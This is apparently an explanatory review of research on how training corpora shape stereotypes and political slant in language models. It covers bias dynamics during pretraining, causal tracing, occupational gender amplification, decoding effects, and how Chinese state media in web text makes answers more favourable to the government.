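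A score of 50% means no preference, but the untrained model scored 46.1% overall and 20.7% on religion. An untrained network gives every token nearly the same probability, and the study divides each sentence's log probability by its length in bytes, so the early scores mostly reflect how many tokens the software splits each sentence into. The religion score rose to 43.2% by the end of training, a move of more than 20 points towards stereotypes, although compared with 50% it looks like a mild lean against them.

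Pythia's score on pairs about race fell from 43.9% to 26.2% in the first 64 training steps, then returned to 44.5% by step 256. The model probably learned which words are common before it learned which words go together, and the names of majority groups are often more common.

Much smaller models follow a similar course. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words rather than continue a text, using 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The models' bias also rose early and then levelled off, while their grammar and knowledge of the world improved more gradually. Among finished models, the more capable ones tended to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones.

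### Whether the preferences follow the corpus

The early timing fits the idea that models copy co-occurrence patterns, but it also fits other explanations. Yahia and colleagues therefore compared each test item's ΔPMI with the strength of the model's preference on that item. For OLMo 2 1B, they counted words in a random sample of the web pages in its corpus. For Pythia 1B, they counted words in the first 21 billion tokens of its training text.

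A simple correlation would be hard to interpret, because models give higher probability to common words and because sentence length affects the score. The researchers controlled for four things:

- how common the words shared by the two sentences are
- the difference between the counts of the words that differ
- the sum of those counts
- the difference in length between the two sentences

They converted every variable to ranks, used regression to remove the part of ΔPMI and of the model's preference that the four controls could predict, and correlated what was left. The result, a partial Spearman correlation, is positive if items with more stereotyped associations in the corpus also tend to be those on which the model prefers the stereotype more strongly.

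The untrained networks showed no such correlation. From step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant at every checkpoint, for both models and both tests. Step 2,000 comes after about 4 billion tokens, or a thousandth of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. At that point OLMo 2 gave the right final word on LAMBADA a probability of around 0.1%. Its preferences on individual items had already begun to line up with the corpus, although its overall CrowS-Pairs score was 47.7%, below the 50% mark above which a model leans towards stereotypes on average. The correlation then rose steeply and stayed fairly stable for the rest of training. It also held for most types of bias when the researchers analysed each type separately.

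These results are correlations, so something else that varies with ΔPMI could be responsible. For example, writers may apply "lazy" to people more readily than "diligent". "Lazy" would then occur more often near the names of all nationalities and be more probable before "people" in any sentence, including one about Italy. The controls cover how common each word is, but not how well it fits the phrase. Counting co-occurrences within 40 words also doesn't distinguish an article that mocks the stereotype from one that repeats it.

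Proof requires changing the text and training again, as Biderman and colleagues did when they swapped pronouns late in Pythia's training. Trhlik and colleagues could change the text from the start because one of their models trains in about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, while a standard one takes over 500. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. The resulting model was clearly less biased than the original. Adding the same number of randomly duplicated sentences instead reduced bias only slightly, so balancing the genders must have caused most of the reduction. Four runs with different random seeds gave similar curves. In a separate experiment, deleting toxic sentences reduced bias more than deleting an equal number of harmless ones.

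Causal evidence from two quite different kinds of model links gender bias to co-occurrence, but for most of the other types of bias in CrowS-Pairs, such as age and nationality, the evidence is still only correlational.

### Causal tracing

Researchers have also looked inside trained models to find where the word for a group affects the prediction. The models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an internal state, a list of numbers. A component called attention passes information between tokens, and another called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's state separately.

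Causal tracing compares three runs of the same model on the same sentence. *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the example "The nurse is crying because", after which the models it studies favour "she" over "he". In the clean run, the researchers record all the internal states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "nurse", which weakens the preference for "she". In the third run they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its clean value, and then measure how much of the preference comes back. They repeat this for every token and layer. The share recovered is

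(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Yahia and colleagues measured a model's preference for stereotypes as the average difference in log probability per token between the stereotyped and the anti-stereotyped sentence. For gender in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, adding noise to the group word lowered this preference from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the group word's original state at the first layer recovered 70% of the drop, bringing the preference back to about 0.21.

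Noise on the group word removed only about 40% of the preference that the test counts as gender bias, leaving 0.145. Across four base models and three types of bias, the proportion removed ranged from 29% to 85%. Other words in the sentence may still have revealed the group, and the noise may not have erased the group word completely. But some of the remaining preference is probably for terms that are more likely in that sentence regardless of the group. If so, sentence-pair tests partly measure something other than stereotyping.

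The researchers also restored only the MLP outputs, or only the attention outputs, at the group word in the first few layers. For gender, the base models recovered these shares of the lost preference:

| Base model | Whole state, first layer | MLP outputs only | Attention outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 70% | 14% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68% | 59% | 1% |
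| Pythia 1B | 64% | 68% | 9% |

The component that carries the bias appears to vary from one model family to another. In an earlier study, *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced gender and race bias in GPT-2 Medium and found the strongest effects at the group word, in the MLPs of the lower layers. In the upper layers, the state of the token just before the stereotyped term mattered more. They concluded that the lower layers memorise patterns such as the co-occurrence of group words with stereotyped terms. Llama and Pythia fit this account, but in Qwen attention has as large an effect as the MLPs, and in OLMo 2 neither component recovers much by itself.

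In all the models, the early state of the group word matters a great deal, partly because of the method itself. The noise enters at the group word, so restoring that word one layer later undoes most of the damage before it can spread. The shift towards the token before the stereotyped term is also expected, because the model computes its prediction there. A harmless fact about nurses would presumably take much the same route. Tracing therefore shows how information about a group moves through the network, but it has not revealed a separate mechanism for stereotypes.

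Noise also produces an input unlike any real text. *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) avoids this by swapping the group word for its counterpart, such as "Mom" for "Dad", and then restoring states from the original sentence. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that, for factual knowledge, tracing results did not indicate which layer to edit, so the layer with the largest effect may not be the best one to modify. A change in one layer can override information held in another.

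Tracing also cannot identify the documents that a stereotype came from. It provides causal evidence of how an internal state affects the output, but finding out how the corpus shaped that state requires experiments like the ones with altered training text.

### A model trained on known books

To study the link between text and internal states, Mahran and Simbeck trained a model on 37 novels by women, a corpus of 7.6 million tokens that was small enough to know well. The model has eight layers, and each token's state is a list of 896 numbers. Its output sounds like nineteenth-century fiction but soon stops making sense. On passages from the same novels that were held out of training, its perplexity was 60, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely tokens.

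Single numbers in a model's state are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that helps separate them. It converts the state into a longer list of units, in this case 2,688 to 4,480 depending on the layer, and sets all but the 50 most active to zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original state from those that remain. With so few units active, each tends to respond to something more specific.

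The researchers trained one autoencoder per layer on sentences from the novels. They then wrote 665 short prompts, such as "The girl" and "His wife", and labelled each with one or more of eleven concepts, including female, male, marriage, wealth, love and scandal. For every unit that responded to some prompts but not to most, they calculated how well its activity separated the prompts with a given concept from the rest, using average precision, which is 1 for perfect separation. They matched each unit to the concept with the highest score and, where the evidence was strong enough, to a runner-up.

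This gave 523 units, four in the first layer and 147 in the seventh. Female had the most units (121), followed by marriage (80), family and society (77 each), and male (74), while scandal had one. The clearest unit responded to male prompts, with an average precision of 0.74, whereas units for female usually responded to another concept as well. In the last layer, marriage shared many units with society and wealth but few with love. Literary scholars likewise say that marriage in these novels is often a matter of money and standing.

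The agreement is suggestive, but the method leaves a lot of room for coincidence. The researchers chose the eleven concepts, so a theme they had not thought of, such as religion, could not appear. Many of the units are weak detectors. The mean average precision was between 0.22 and 0.27 in every layer. A unit that ranked the prompts at random would score roughly the concept's share of the prompts, which is at least 9% for a typical concept and higher where prompts have several labels. Choosing the best of eleven concepts for each unit also raises the scores. Some of the overlap between concepts may come from the prompts themselves, since "His wife" counts as male, female and marriage.

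The study also has no comparison model. Readers can recognise the novels in the results, but they might recognise the same novels just as easily in the output of a model trained on Dickens and Trollope, or on modern romance. Training the same network on one of those collections and using the same prompts would show how much of the pattern comes from these particular books.

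## From proportions in the corpus to proportions in generated text

Yahia and colleagues' correlations show that a model leans towards a stereotype where its corpus does, but not how far. A model that doubled every skew in its corpus could have the same correlation as one that copied them exactly. Researchers disagree about which is closer to the truth. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models are "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias". The mathematics of pretraining suggests otherwise, since a model that exaggerates a skew has a higher loss than one that matches it.

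### Women's share in Dolma and in OLMo's replies

The most direct comparison for text is the study of Dolma and the first OLMo models by Thaler and colleagues, which came out as a preprint in 2024 and at the LREC conference in 2026. From their samples of up to 100,000 documents per occupation, they calculated Fₒ, women's share of the gendered words that appear in the same sentence as occupation o. With equal shares as the reference, the stereotype score for the whole corpus is an average over the occupations:

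score = (1/220) Σₒ |Fₒ − 0.5|

It can range from 0 to 0.5.

They then gave the base model, OLMo 7B, 23 openings to complete for each occupation. Thirteen were neutral ("On a typical day, the plumber"), five were complimentary and five were critical ("The negligent plumber fails at"). They collected 50 completions of each opening under each of four decoding settings, about a million in all, and sorted them into male and female by their gendered words.

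In Dolma, female words are in the majority for only 28 of the 220 occupations, and the replies skew even further towards men. The average score rises from 0.25 in Dolma to 0.35 in the replies, and women's share falls by an average of 8.52 percentage points. The table gives the figures for six of the 22 sectors.

| Sector | Score in Dolma | Score in replies | Change in women's share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
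| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | −7.29 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.21 | 0.35 | −15.70 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 | −12.59 |
| Education and libraries | 0.14 | 0.17 | −4.58 |
| Personal care and service | 0.08 | 0.02 | −5.63 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | +2.69 |

Construction leans male, so its score of 0.37 in Dolma means that women account for 50 − 37 = 13% of gendered mentions in the corpus. The score of 0.43 for the model's replies means that women's share there is only 7%.

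The sector scores seem to come from pooled shares, so skews in opposite directions cancel. Cleaning has only four occupations, and homemaker's score of 0.348 alone would bring the sector's average to 0.087, but the reported score is 0.02. This cancelling probably also explains why the overall averages are higher than most sectors' scores.

In personal care, women's share fell from about 58% in Dolma to about 52% in the replies. If the model exaggerated stereotypes, that share should have risen. Cleaning was the only sector where women's share rose. So the main change between the corpus and the replies is a general shift towards men, which enlarges the skew in male-dominated work and shrinks it in personal care.

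### What "amplify" means in the study

The word "amplify" can mislead here. Thaler and colleagues measure amplification as

(1/220) Σₒ (Gₒ − Tₒ)

where Gₒ is women's share in the generated text and Tₒ is their share in the training text. They describe positive values as amplification of bias and negative values as de-amplification. But the formula only tracks whether women's share went up or down. If a model raised the share of women among plumbers from 5% to 15%, it would score +10, although the skew had shrunk. By the same formula, the base model's −8.52 would be de-amplification, yet their abstract says that the model amplifies bias. The two statements are compatible once "de-amplified" is read as "made less female". In most occupations, where women are already the minority, that makes the skew larger.

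Another formula, which Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used for pictures, avoids the problem by comparing distances from an even split:

(1/N) Σₒ (|Gₒ − 50| − |Tₒ − 50|)

Here construction gets about +6 and personal care about −6. Over all occupations, the figure for OLMo is the difference between the two average scores, or about +10 points. (Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations that switch from one side to the other, so theirs would differ slightly.)

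### Decoding

Decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text, can increase a skew even when those probabilities match the proportions in the corpus. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "he" 70% and "she" 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so the probabilities become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. At a temperature of 1, the system samples from the model's original probabilities.

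Two other common settings exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, which doesn't change the ratio of "he" to "she" if both are kept. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If "he" has a probability of 91% and "she" 8%, a top-p of 0.9 removes "she".

Thaler and colleagues compared plain sampling at temperature 1 with top-k of 40, top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7. If a reply's gender depended on a single choice of pronoun, a temperature of 0.7 would lower construction's share from 13% to 6%, close to the 7% they found. But it would also raise personal care's share from 58% to 61%, whereas they found that this share fell. They report that the bias grows under every setting, including plain sampling, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

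In their regressions, decoding and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variance in women's share. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the variance presumably comes from differences between occupations, such as carpenters and nurses. If women's share typically varied by 20 points around its average, 3% of the variance would still allow the settings to move it by three or four points, which is too little to explain a fall of 8.5 points but isn't negligible. The settings were also fairly mild, with no temperature below 0.7.

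Gadhia and colleagues tested temperatures as low as 0.2 and found a larger effect. In the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 3 taken together, more of the workers in the stories were women at lower temperatures, whereas the "he" and "she" example suggests there would be fewer in male-dominated jobs. Their estimate implies that if women were 60% of the workers in an occupation's stories at a temperature of 0.2, they would be about 37% at 1.0.

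One possible explanation is that lowering the temperature favours the most probable tokens, which may not belong to the more probable gender. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model calls its worker Sarah 20% of the time and divides the other 80% equally among ten male names. At a temperature of 0.5, Sarah's share rises to 38%, and at 0.2 it reaches 91%. So a developer can't assume that a lower temperature increases the majority gender's share.

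Other recent tests also found fairly small effects on gender. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, switched the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Women's share of the protagonists in its stories about workers rose only from 78.6% to 81.7%, but this average over 60 occupations could stay nearly the same even if each occupation became more one-sided. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that raising the temperature of GPT-OSS-20B from 0.3 to 0.7 modestly changed its choice of pronouns. The higher temperature also weakened the correlation between those pronouns and cultural stereotypes in prompts without an earlier gender cue, as the simple theory predicts.

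Decoding can matter more when the test measures how a text portrays people. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) varied the decoding settings of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and counted the sentences that gave their subject low social standing. As they raised GPT-2's temperature, the proportion of these sentences rose from 26.6% to 32.9% for men and from 15.6% to 28.1% for women. The gap shrank from 11 points to about 5 only because the proportion rose more for women, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

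### Amplification in diffusion language models

Amplification by decoding is much clearer in diffusion language models, a newer type that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, often out of order. Che and colleagues studied two, LLaDA and Dream. Before each model filled in any blanks, they measured its probability that a story's protagonist would be a woman, and they checked that this matched exact sampling. They could then compare the finished stories with these probabilities, so differences between the prompts and the corpus could not affect the result.

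At each step, LLaDA's default method draws a token for every blank and keeps the tokens with the highest probabilities. If it draws "she" where "he" was more probable, it is more likely to discard the draw and try again later. The researchers estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more probable option by about 2.3, which lowers a 40% chance of the less probable option to 22%. Raising the temperature barely helps, because the method still rejects the improbable draws.

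LLaDA writes a story in blocks of 32 tokens, and within each block its default method fills in the most probable words first. These words tend to create a context that leans male, so the stories can favor men even when the model's probabilities favor women. For example, LLaDA gives a 66% probability to the manager in a story being a woman. Sharpening alone would have raised that figure, but the default method wrote a woman as the manager in only 21% of stories.

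So a decoding method can amplify bias. But the OLMo models, like most language models, write from left to right, and sampling them at a temperature of 1 does not amplify bias. If OLMo's replies sampled this way are still more male than Dolma, either the model learned the wrong proportions or the two sets of counts measure different things.

### Whether the two counts are comparable

Several features of the OLMo study could make a model seem to amplify a skew that it only reproduces. The corpus count includes any gendered word in the same sentence as the occupation, so "She called the plumber" adds a female mention for plumbers. Suppose that only 5% of the plumbers in a corpus are women, but that 30% of the gendered words counted for "plumber" refer to someone else, who is a woman half the time. The measured share of women is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%. A model that made 5% of its plumbers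 women would match the corpus exactly but seem to have greatly increased the skew. The count also misses the pronoun in "The plumber arrived at nine. He was soaked", because it is in the next sentence.

Thaler and colleagues instead discarded every reply that contained both male and female words, which can also exaggerate a skew. If a reply had two gendered words, each independently male with a probability of 70%, then 49% of replies would be all male, 9% all female and the rest mixed. Of the replies that remained, 84% would be male, the same share as at a temperature of 0.5. Real replies are mostly about one person, so their gendered words usually agree and the true effect must be much smaller. But if the other people mentioned in the replies are more often men, the rule discards more replies about women than about men. That would lower women's share even in jobs where they are the majority,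 as happened in personal care.

The word lists cause further errors. They cover only two genders, and replies that identify the worker only by name or as "they" are not counted. One prompt begins "I am a plumber, my name is". Because the male list includes "husband", a plumber who mentions her husband and uses no female words is counted as a man.

The prompts may matter most. "The plumber is" doesn't indicate gender, but sentences in a corpus often do, and writers are probably more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Seshadri and colleagues measured how much this matters for Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text and was trained on pictures with captions. For each of 62 occupations, they compared the people in 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation with the people in 500 pictures generated from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the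 face of an engineer".

At first, the model seemed to amplify the skew by 12.57 points. But 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. Suppose that 20 of 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. About 6 of the women and 56 of the men would then have captions without gender words, so women would make up only about 10% of that group. A prompt that doesn't mention gender resembles those captions, so a model that generated 10% women in response would be reproducing the proportion in the matching training data.

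The researchers tried to match captions and prompts more closely, and the apparent amplification shrank each time:

| Comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

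The last row slightly understates the model's amplification, because many captions specify the gender and the model follows them. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Matching also left some amplification unexplained, especially for the prompt "A portrait photo of", where 8.72 points remained after both adjustments.

### How much of the amplification is real

The OLMo comparison has the same problem as the one for the picture generator. Thaler and colleagues compared replies to gender-neutral prompts with all the sampled sentences that mention an occupation, including those that specify a gender, and did not adjust for the difference. Their 10-point increase is therefore probably an overestimate of what the model added, though it shouldn't be expected to shrink by the same fraction as the picture generator's, because OLMo is a different kind of model. Women's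 share still did fall in the text OLMo wrote in reply to those prompts.

A text version of the caption test would help settle the question. Researchers could take Dolma passages that mention a plumber, cut each one off before the first gendered word, have the base model continue it at a temperature of 1, and apply the same counting rules to the continuations and the original endings. Any remaining difference would be much harder to attribute to the prompts or the word lists.

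*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* bases its broader claim on studies that found larger effects in models than in "the training data and the humans who produced it". These are separate comparisons, because a model can show a stronger bias than people do in an experiment and still match its corpus. What people publish online differs from how they answer a psychologist's questions. The paper also argues that some biases, such as a preference for text written by language models, are unlikely to come from the training data. If so, these biases are new rather than amplified from the corpus.

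Base models also do not always shift towards men. Gadhia and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model, released in 2025, made workers female more often than US labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of 84 occupations. The original OLMo mostly erred towards men. The prompts were different, and so was the training data, which included some assistant-style text even before post-training. Gadhia and colleagues did not count genders in OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, so it is unclear whether the model reversed a male skew or reproduced more balanced proportions. Across all the versions they tested, the occupations still followed a familiar order, with carpenters and mechanics the least likely to be women and secretaries and nurses the most likely.

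## What happens when slanted documents are added to the training text

A model's political positions can resemble those in its corpus without having come from it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared models' positions with those in their training data on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. In every pretraining corpus they sampled, a classifier rated between 1.66 and 2.55 times as many documents left-leaning as right-leaning. The models mostly leaned left too, and the correlation between the positions in a training set and those of its model averaged 0.88. But the pretraining corpora also resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so OLMo 3's answers would probably have correlated almost as well with the Pile, which it never trained on. Ceron and colleagues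 don't treat their result as causal. Testing for a cause requires changing the training text, as it does with gender.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained two small existing models further on added documents, a method called continued pretraining. The models were RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. The researchers used six sets of documents of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and the same three kinds of Reddit posts. To avoid creating hateful models, they first used a classifier to remove text that might be hateful.

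Each model then responded to the 62 statements of the political compass, an online questionnaire. The questionnaire scores social views from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and economic views from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The models generally shifted towards the political leaning of the text added to their training, whether left or right. The extra training alone can't explain these shifts in opposite directions.

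Most of the shifts were small. The largest came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, Reddit posts changed its social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. The researchers also tried to produce an extreme model by training RoBERTa for longer on more partisan text, but its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score remained far from either end of the scale.

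The measurements are rough. GPT-2 seldom said directly whether it agreed with a statement, so a second model had to classify its replies as agreeing or disagreeing. For example, given the statement that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, GPT-2 wrote about women entrepreneurs and whom they would hire. Feng and colleagues also mention that critics consider the political compass vague and biased towards libertarian answers.

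### Chinese state text in an open corpus

The most thorough evidence comes from the six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). They concern governments, mainly China's, rather than political parties.

The first study looked for state-coordinated text in the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from web crawls. The researchers compared each document with news articles that the state had scripted and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. As the companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* explains, they split every document into runs of five words and measured the overlap by cosine similarity, which is 0 for two documents with no runs in common and 1 for two with the same runs in the same proportions.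 They counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. That is roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher for political subjects and reached 24% among documents that used terms for the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee. A match requires only shared wording, so a critical essay that quoted a party resolution at length could also count.

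Only about 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. Newspapers, apps and ordinary websites had presumably recirculated the rest. Counting pages by address therefore gives a much lower figure than counting matches. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched another multilingual corpus, FineWeb-2, for state media addresses and found them on 0.2% of the Chinese pages. In CulturaX, 12% of the 1.64% that matched is also about 0.2%. The corpora and site lists differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but official addresses clearly account for only a small part of the text.

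Companies don't publish their corpora, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised such text. The researchers chose 2,000 distinctive phrases, half from state-coordinated media and half from the general Chinese web, and gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3, the first half of each phrase to continue. A completion counted as memorised if its edit distance from the real ending was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the general ones. Official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might have guessed some endings from similar slogans, but it would still have had to learn those slogans in training.

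### Adding state media to Llama 2

Neither of these studies shows that the text affects answers. For the third study, Waight and colleagues retrained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose it because its original training text contained little or no Chinese state media, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ …*.

They continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text:

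- news articles scripted by the state
- other articles from state-controlled media
- general web text from CulturaX

Comparing the first two separates the effect of the script from that of ordinary state journalism, and the third shows the effect of simply adding more Chinese text. The baseline was Llama 2 with instruction fine-tuning but none of these documents. The researchers asked the baseline and the model trained on the added documents questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and GPT-4o judged which answer was more favourable. If the documents made no difference, each model would give the more favourable answer 50% of the time.

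After only 6,400 scripted documents, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. This percentage doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were, so a model whose answers were all slightly warmer could get the same result. But some of the differences were large. The researchers' own article in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, gives an example in which the models were asked whether China is an autocracy. The baseline model answered that it is. After 64,000 scripted documents, the retrained model answered that China is a democracy whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

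The companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then general web text. The 80% figure therefore combines the effect of the slant with the effect of adding any Chinese web text. The difference between scripted news and general web text is a better estimate of the slant's effect.

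There are several possible reasons why general text also moved the answers. CulturaX contains state-coordinated documents, and they are common on political subjects. Writers in China also publish less criticism than they would without censorship, so even text with no official wording may lean towards the government. Training on more Chinese text may also have made the model's answers fuller and more fluent, which the judge wrongly counted as approval. A fourth corpus, with an equal amount of Chinese text critical of the government, would have helped test this explanation. If fluency were the main cause, training on that text would also have led to answers being judged more favourable.

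### Why the language of the question matters

The retrained Llama 2 shifted more when questioned in Chinese than in English, as the formula for predictions from a mixed corpus implies. The formula gives a source more weight when text like the prompt is common in it. Long passages of Chinese almost never appear on English pages, so the model relies mostly on what it learned from Chinese pages when questioned in Chinese.

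Suppose that 5% of a corpus's documents about party plenums are in Chinese, and that 24% of these are state-coordinated, compared with 0.5% of the English ones. Only the 24% is a real figure. State-coordinated text then makes up about 1.7% of all documents on the subject, but close to 24% of those that matter most for a question in Chinese.

Slanted text in one language can affect answers in others, since a model uses the same parameters for all of them. After Llama 2 was trained on Chinese state media, its answers also became more favourable in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. These languages share many tokens with Chinese, so training on Chinese text changes the model's predictions in them.

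In small languages, a few state outlets can supply a large part of the available text. Li and colleagues found that state media accounted for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. Some of these outlets are editorially independent, but government-controlled ones supplied 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. State media made up 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of those came from independent public broadcasters.

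State media are much rarer in English, making up between 0.2% and 0.6% of pages in each crawl. Controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Their share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, because state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19%. Much of the change came after mid-2024, when independent broadcasters began to block crawlers in large numbers and most controlled ones did not. Blocking has therefore changed the mix of sources, at least among state media in English.

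### Chinese and English answers compared

If commercial models trained on similar text, they should also give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Nine annotators compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each came from, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 75.3% of the comparisons about China. For questions on other subjects, the rate was no different from chance, which suggests that the model was not simply more complimentary in Chinese.

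Osmonbekov reports that language models acting as judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The same pattern appeared with questions from real users.

Because these models date from 2023 and 2024 and the paper spent almost a year and a half in review, the researchers repeated the tests on newer models in 2026. *Model Audit*, another companion page, gives the results for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each answered 828 political questions about six countries in both languages. A panel of six models then compared the answers in translation, in both English and Chinese. All nine models were more favourable to China when answering in Chinese.

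The gap was smallest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, where the Chinese-language answer won only 59% of the time. Its English answers were already strongly favourable to China, and when the researchers compared models in the same language, it was the most favourable to China in both languages. The small gap therefore didn't mean the model was neutral, because a gap between languages can't measure a slant that is present in all of them.

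Another reason Chinese models are a less reliable test of the effect of training text is that their slant may come from developers complying with the law. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China's regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Consistent results for American models are harder to explain by legal compliance.

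Most other tests of prompt language have found an effect in the same direction. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text framed issues in line with the Chinese state in 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of answers to English ones. Every model showed the increase, and its size was about the same regardless of the model's country of origin. This suggests a shared cause, and Chinese web text is the obvious candidate.

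There is at least one exception that the share of state text in each language can't explain. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark on the sovereignty of Taiwan, DeepSeek Chat scored 40 percentage points lower in English than in Chinese. Later choices by the model's developer could explain the gap. The paper suggests that the developer may have trained the model to promote Beijing's position to foreigners, but calls this speculative.

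### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. The researchers chose countries that are home to most of the world's speakers of their national language, because text in that language is likely to reflect the country's own media. Spanish text, for example, comes from many countries, so it would reveal little about any one government. They asked each model about each country's leaders and institutions in the national language and in English, and calculated how often the answer in the national language was more favourable.

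In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the local-language answers tended to favour those in power. In countries with a free press, the local-language and English answers differed little, though in some the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

*Cross-National Audit* describes the 2026 repetition, which used about 135 questions per country, and reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers in the newer models. Squaring this gives 0.79, so differences in press freedom can account statistically for about four fifths of the variation between countries. The correlation is this high partly because each country's score averages many answers, which removes most of the randomness. A single answer in Vietnamese may still be more critical than its English counterpart.

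Countries with less press freedom also tend to be poorer, and many have less text online, so the models may be less capable in their languages. A model that is weak in Turkmen might fall back on bland, positive statements even if no government had influenced its training text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the result is correlational, and rely on the Chinese case for evidence of the mechanism. Comparing countries that differ in press freedom but whose languages have similar amounts of text online would help rule out weak language ability as the explanation.

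### Objections to a training-text explanation

Post-training is another possible source of the differences between languages. Osmonbekov also reports that Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models, in identical terms, for material criticising the governments of ten countries. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer ones. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to write flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. A model that knows about those laws and learned caution in post-training could refuse such requests even if its corpus contained no pro-government text.

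Refusals do not account for the main results, though. The 2026 repetition excluded every question that a model had refused in either language, and the pattern remained. But this probably removed some of the most sensitive questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in the comparison between countries, so its results cover only two thirds of them. The audits also can't rule out that post-training changes the tone of the answers that models do give. To explain the pattern, however, it would have to do so in much the same way at several competing companies, and in languages to which they probably devote little attention.

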